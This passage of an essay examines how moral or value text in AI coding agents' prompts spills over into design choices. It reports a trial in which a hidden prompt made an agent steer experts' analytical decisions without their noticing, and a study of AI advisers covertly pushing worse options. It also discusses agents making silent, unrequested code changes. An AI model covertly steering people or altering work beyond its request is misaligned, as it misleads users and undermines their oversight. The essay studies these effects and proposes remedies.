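If such an experiment found that a moral paragraph changes an agent's designs, developers would still have to decide whether they wanted the change. A good programmer's character also shows in ordinary work, and few people would call that a defect. But colleagues usually know what kind of person the programmer is, and they can ask why the programmer chose one design over another.

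### The case for letting values into the work

After reviewing 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, Cheong and colleagues argue that ethics can't be separated from the rest of engineering, because ethical questions come up inside code review, configuration and requirements. Their title comes from separation of concerns, the practice of giving each part of a program one job so that people can test or replace it alone. By their argument, a team can't deal with privacy just by putting its rules in one module, checking them there and leaving the rest of the code to engineers. They borrow the term "ethical fading" for cases in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision. For example, an agent might pick how long to keep user data, and a developer might approve the change after seeing only lines of code, perhaps without anyone having deliberately chosen that period.

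This argument supports less spillover than it seems to. A privacy paragraph is meant to shorten data retention, but that doesn't mean it should also affect how the agent packs circles. A better reason to tolerate some spillover is that nobody knows in advance which tasks contain a hidden choice like the one about data retention. Concern for users that applies only to tasks labelled "ethical" will miss the unlabelled ones. Applying it to every task could catch them, but may also affect work in which no user has a stake.

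An example with invented numbers shows how much review time spillover could take. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 tasks each contain a choice that affects users and that the developer hasn't noticed. The agent raises 15 of these choices with a moral paragraph in its system prompt and 5 without it. On the other 980 tasks, the paragraph leads to an unrequested change 10% of the time, or 98 changes. If a developer needs five minutes to review and reject each one, the team spends about eight hours to catch ten more choices. A hospital would probably accept that, but the maker of a puzzle game might not.

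AI companies have a second reason for relying on values, which is that rules often don't cover the situation at hand. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation. But the constitution generally favours good values and judgment, as one might trust an experienced professional without a checklist. They admit that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability." They think rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. By that standard, code that moves money needs more rules than a prototype does.

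OpenAI gave a similar reason when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised Spec's five values are faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following professional norms and doing reliable work.

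On this definition, reliable work is part of care. Professional ethics has long included doing good work. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, for example, lists high-quality work and professional competence among its members' responsibilities. Anthropic also includes skill and judgment in its description of a "good, wise, and virtuous agent." If an agent tests its code more thoroughly because its prompt asks for care in this sense, it is following the prompt.

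OpenAI also removed passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity from the Spec because it counted them as style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the removal in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. On the wording view, removing them should change little apart from tone, but on the shared-character view it could also change working habits. Whether kindness is a matter of style is therefore partly an empirical question.

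### The case against

People want tools to behave predictably, and the two companies' documents limit an agent's discretion. The Spec warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may raise an overlooked consequence, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what a user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Askell and colleagues apply much the same principle to code. Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them, and it shouldn't switch away from the programming language the user is using.

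Extra caution and extra text also cost money, as the experiments with long prompts showed, but a developer can notice a larger bill more easily than a change of design. In the fishing-net experiment, programs written under the openness statement were more than four times as long as those written under the conservation statement. Ordinary value text may have a much smaller effect, but a manager who praised boldness in an instruction file to raise morale could end up with a lot more code to maintain, even though nobody had decided that the project needed it.

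A reviewer looking for bugs might not catch this, because both designs may be sound. The remaining safeguard is the person working with the agent, who might notice that it favours one kind of solution and ask about the other.

### A randomized trial of hidden leans

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions. Anthropic tested that assumption in a trial. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports how 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, worked with an agent that had a hidden preference.

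The participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service helped farms, then recommend extending it to every farm or discontinuing it. Along the way they faced four analytical decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
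- whether to compare farms' adjusted levels of productivity or their changes over time
- whether to cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count each farm equally or weight it by production

Both options were defensible in each case. For every decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that a hidden system prompt told the agent which option to favour, but also required it to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

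Each row of the table gives the effect of the agent's lean in percentage points. The first row covers the four analytical decisions. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and went against it 14% of the time, so the effect is 72 points.

| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
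| Switching sides after taking a position | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't match one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other side. The effect was 53 percentage points, so they must have switched in only about 7% of cases when the agent agreed with them.

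The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the recommendation also depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the four analytical leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion more through the steps leading up to it than by arguing for it directly.

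When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Someone who finds an argument convincing can reasonably give it as a reason without naming its source, so these results don't necessarily show self-deception.

The larger problem is that participants often heard only one side. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and in 39% of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Suggestions can also sway people when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', although the estate agents largely denied it.

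凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. This seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals did a data-science task with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check. Both results could be right, because expertise helps people find mistakes and neither option in Anthropic's trial was a mistake.

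Giving up the agent would be a poor solution. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also longer without AI, at 90 minutes compared with 65.

### From an assigned lean to a value prompt

The trial's hidden prompts gave the agent a particular option to favour, such as yield per hectare. A value prompt hardly ever does that, so it can affect the finished work only if two things happen. The prompt has to change which option the agent favours, and the person has to go along with the agent. The trial measured the second of these. A rough estimate of the overall effect is

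share of final choices changed ≈ share of agent's leans reversed by the prompt × 0.72

If a paragraph about care reversed the agent's lean on 10% of design decisions, about 7% of the final choices would change. This estimate assumes that a reversed lean changes the final choice 72% of the time, which is probably too high for ordinary work, where the agent isn't told to argue for one side.

Some evidence also suggests that the first share can be close to zero. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents on a social-science question after stating a belief against immigration in their prompts. Both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and their choices of method did not detectably shift in the direction seen in human researchers with such beliefs. A belief about immigration isn't a moral value, and building a statistical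 model involves different choices from designing software. But the result is a reason not to assume that every opinion in a prompt will affect the work.

The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence on work that matters more to them. Developers choosing a database for their own product might therefore resist more than analysts advising an imaginary cooperative.

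Removing the value text wouldn't make the agent neutral, however. In a check with no assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A developer who deletes a moral paragraph may be replacing one preference they didn't choose with another, the model's default. If many teams use the same model, their agreement will also look like independent confirmation when it isn't.

### Wanted and unwanted changes

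The same sentence about caring for users could lead an agent to write a clearer error message or to rewrite a module that nobody asked it to touch. Most developers would welcome the clearer message but be annoyed by the rewrite. The table pairs plausible examples of welcome and unwelcome changes.

| Request | Probably welcome | Probably unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a crash when a file is missing | The error message names the file | The agent rewrites all the file handling |
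| Fix one bug | The agent reports a second bug | The agent fixes the second bug without mentioning it |
| Speed up a sorting routine | The agent times the old and new versions | The agent keeps the slow version because it is familiar |
| Clear out old test data | The agent asks before deleting the only copy | The agent asks before every edit |
| Write a retry loop, although a helper exists | The agent mentions the helper and lets the developer decide | The agent keeps quiet to avoid disagreement |

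Most of the welcome changes are quick to review and easy to reject. The silent bug fix can cause problems even if it is only two correct lines, because the developer doesn't know to look at them and another part of the program might rely on the old behaviour. Whether a change is welcome also depends on the project. Someone entering a programming contest may want the rewrite, while someone maintaining a payroll system probably doesn't.

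A reasonable test is whether the developer would have agreed to the change if the agent had proposed it first. The agent can't always predict the answer, and the Spec's warning about paternalism applies. The agent should ask before making a resource-intensive or hidden change.

### Who should choose

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns authority through a chain of command. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This settles whose instructions prevail, but not who should choose a preference that nobody has stated.

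It makes sense for the people who bear the consequences to make that choice. Maintainers have to work with long programs and unusual algorithms, so the team should decide how bold its agent is. But leaked data or an inaccessible screen may harm other people, and a user shouldn't be free to waive those people's interests. Mowshowitz regrets that the Spec's instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Letting users override it seems fine when the side effect is a messy project folder, but less so when it affects someone outside the conversation.

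Responsibility is another reason to keep design choices with the team. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) argues that someone must be able to explain exactly what an agent changed and why it was safe. A person who can explain the code but not why the agent preferred it can give only part of that explanation. Cheong and colleagues point out that a phrase like "the agent decided" doesn't identify who is accountable.

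Lasser imagines companies adding their core values to the system prompt of every agent they use. Employees would keep their freedom to decide, while the organisation moved in a chosen direction. Inspectors could read the prompt and compare it with the company's public promises. But Lasser warns of a decision "monoculture", in which everyone's choices become so alike that they fail together. A value prompt that improves each project a little could still be bad for a company that relies on its teams to try different things.

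### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to write engineering priorities separately from moral ones. A system prompt with instructions to be honest and considerate could also include, in a separate section, "prefer small changes to existing code" and "propose a rewrite before starting one." The agent then has less to infer from the moral text, and a reviewer can tell which instruction a change was meant to follow.

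An experiment on data analysis gives this some support. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) compared framings in which the expected result either fitted or opposed a model's prior beliefs. With neutral instructions, GLM-5.2's conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between the framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified measurements taken after the exposure, which could distort that estimate. Specific instructions helped, but more than half of the gap remained, and writing them requires a developer who already knows the right analysis.

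Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having. Cheong and colleagues suggest recording which agent and configuration produced each change and who approved it. If a project's designs start to look alike, the team can then check whether the shift coincided with a new paragraph in the instruction file. But publishing the instructions doesn't reveal their effects, and values that a model learned in training don't appear in any file. Users' satisfaction isn't a reliable guide to these effects either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting worse options. In financial decisions, preferences shifted towards those options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called these advisers helpful. Users would find it even harder to notice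 an agent steering them towards options that were different but no worse.

Teams can also test value text before adopting it by running some of their own past tasks with and without it, then comparing the designs as well as the scores. A few runs will reveal only large effects. Detecting small ones takes a factorial experiment, which is realistic for an AI company but not for most developers. Even Anthropic, after weeks of internal testing, missed the harm done by its 25-word limit. A small trial can still rule out severe failures, such as an agent that stops running tests.

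Having the agent flag its choices deals with the problem most directly. Turner thinks a carefully written AGENTS.md file can make an agent state its analytical choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Cheong and colleagues recommend that the description of each code change list every choice the task left open, and that the agent stop and ask about types of choice the team has reserved for people. Nobody has tested their recommendations with software teams, and an agent can flag only what it recognises as a choice. A long list of trivial decisions would also make the important ones hard to find, so a team should name the kinds it cares about.

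The timing of a flag matters too. In 77% of decisions in Anthropic's trial, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken a position. A balanced explanation that arrives after a recommendation may come too late to undo the first impression. KIberblick therefore advises people to write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent, and Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first. For a choice of database or algorithm, this takes a minute or two and gives developers their own view to compare with the agent's answer.
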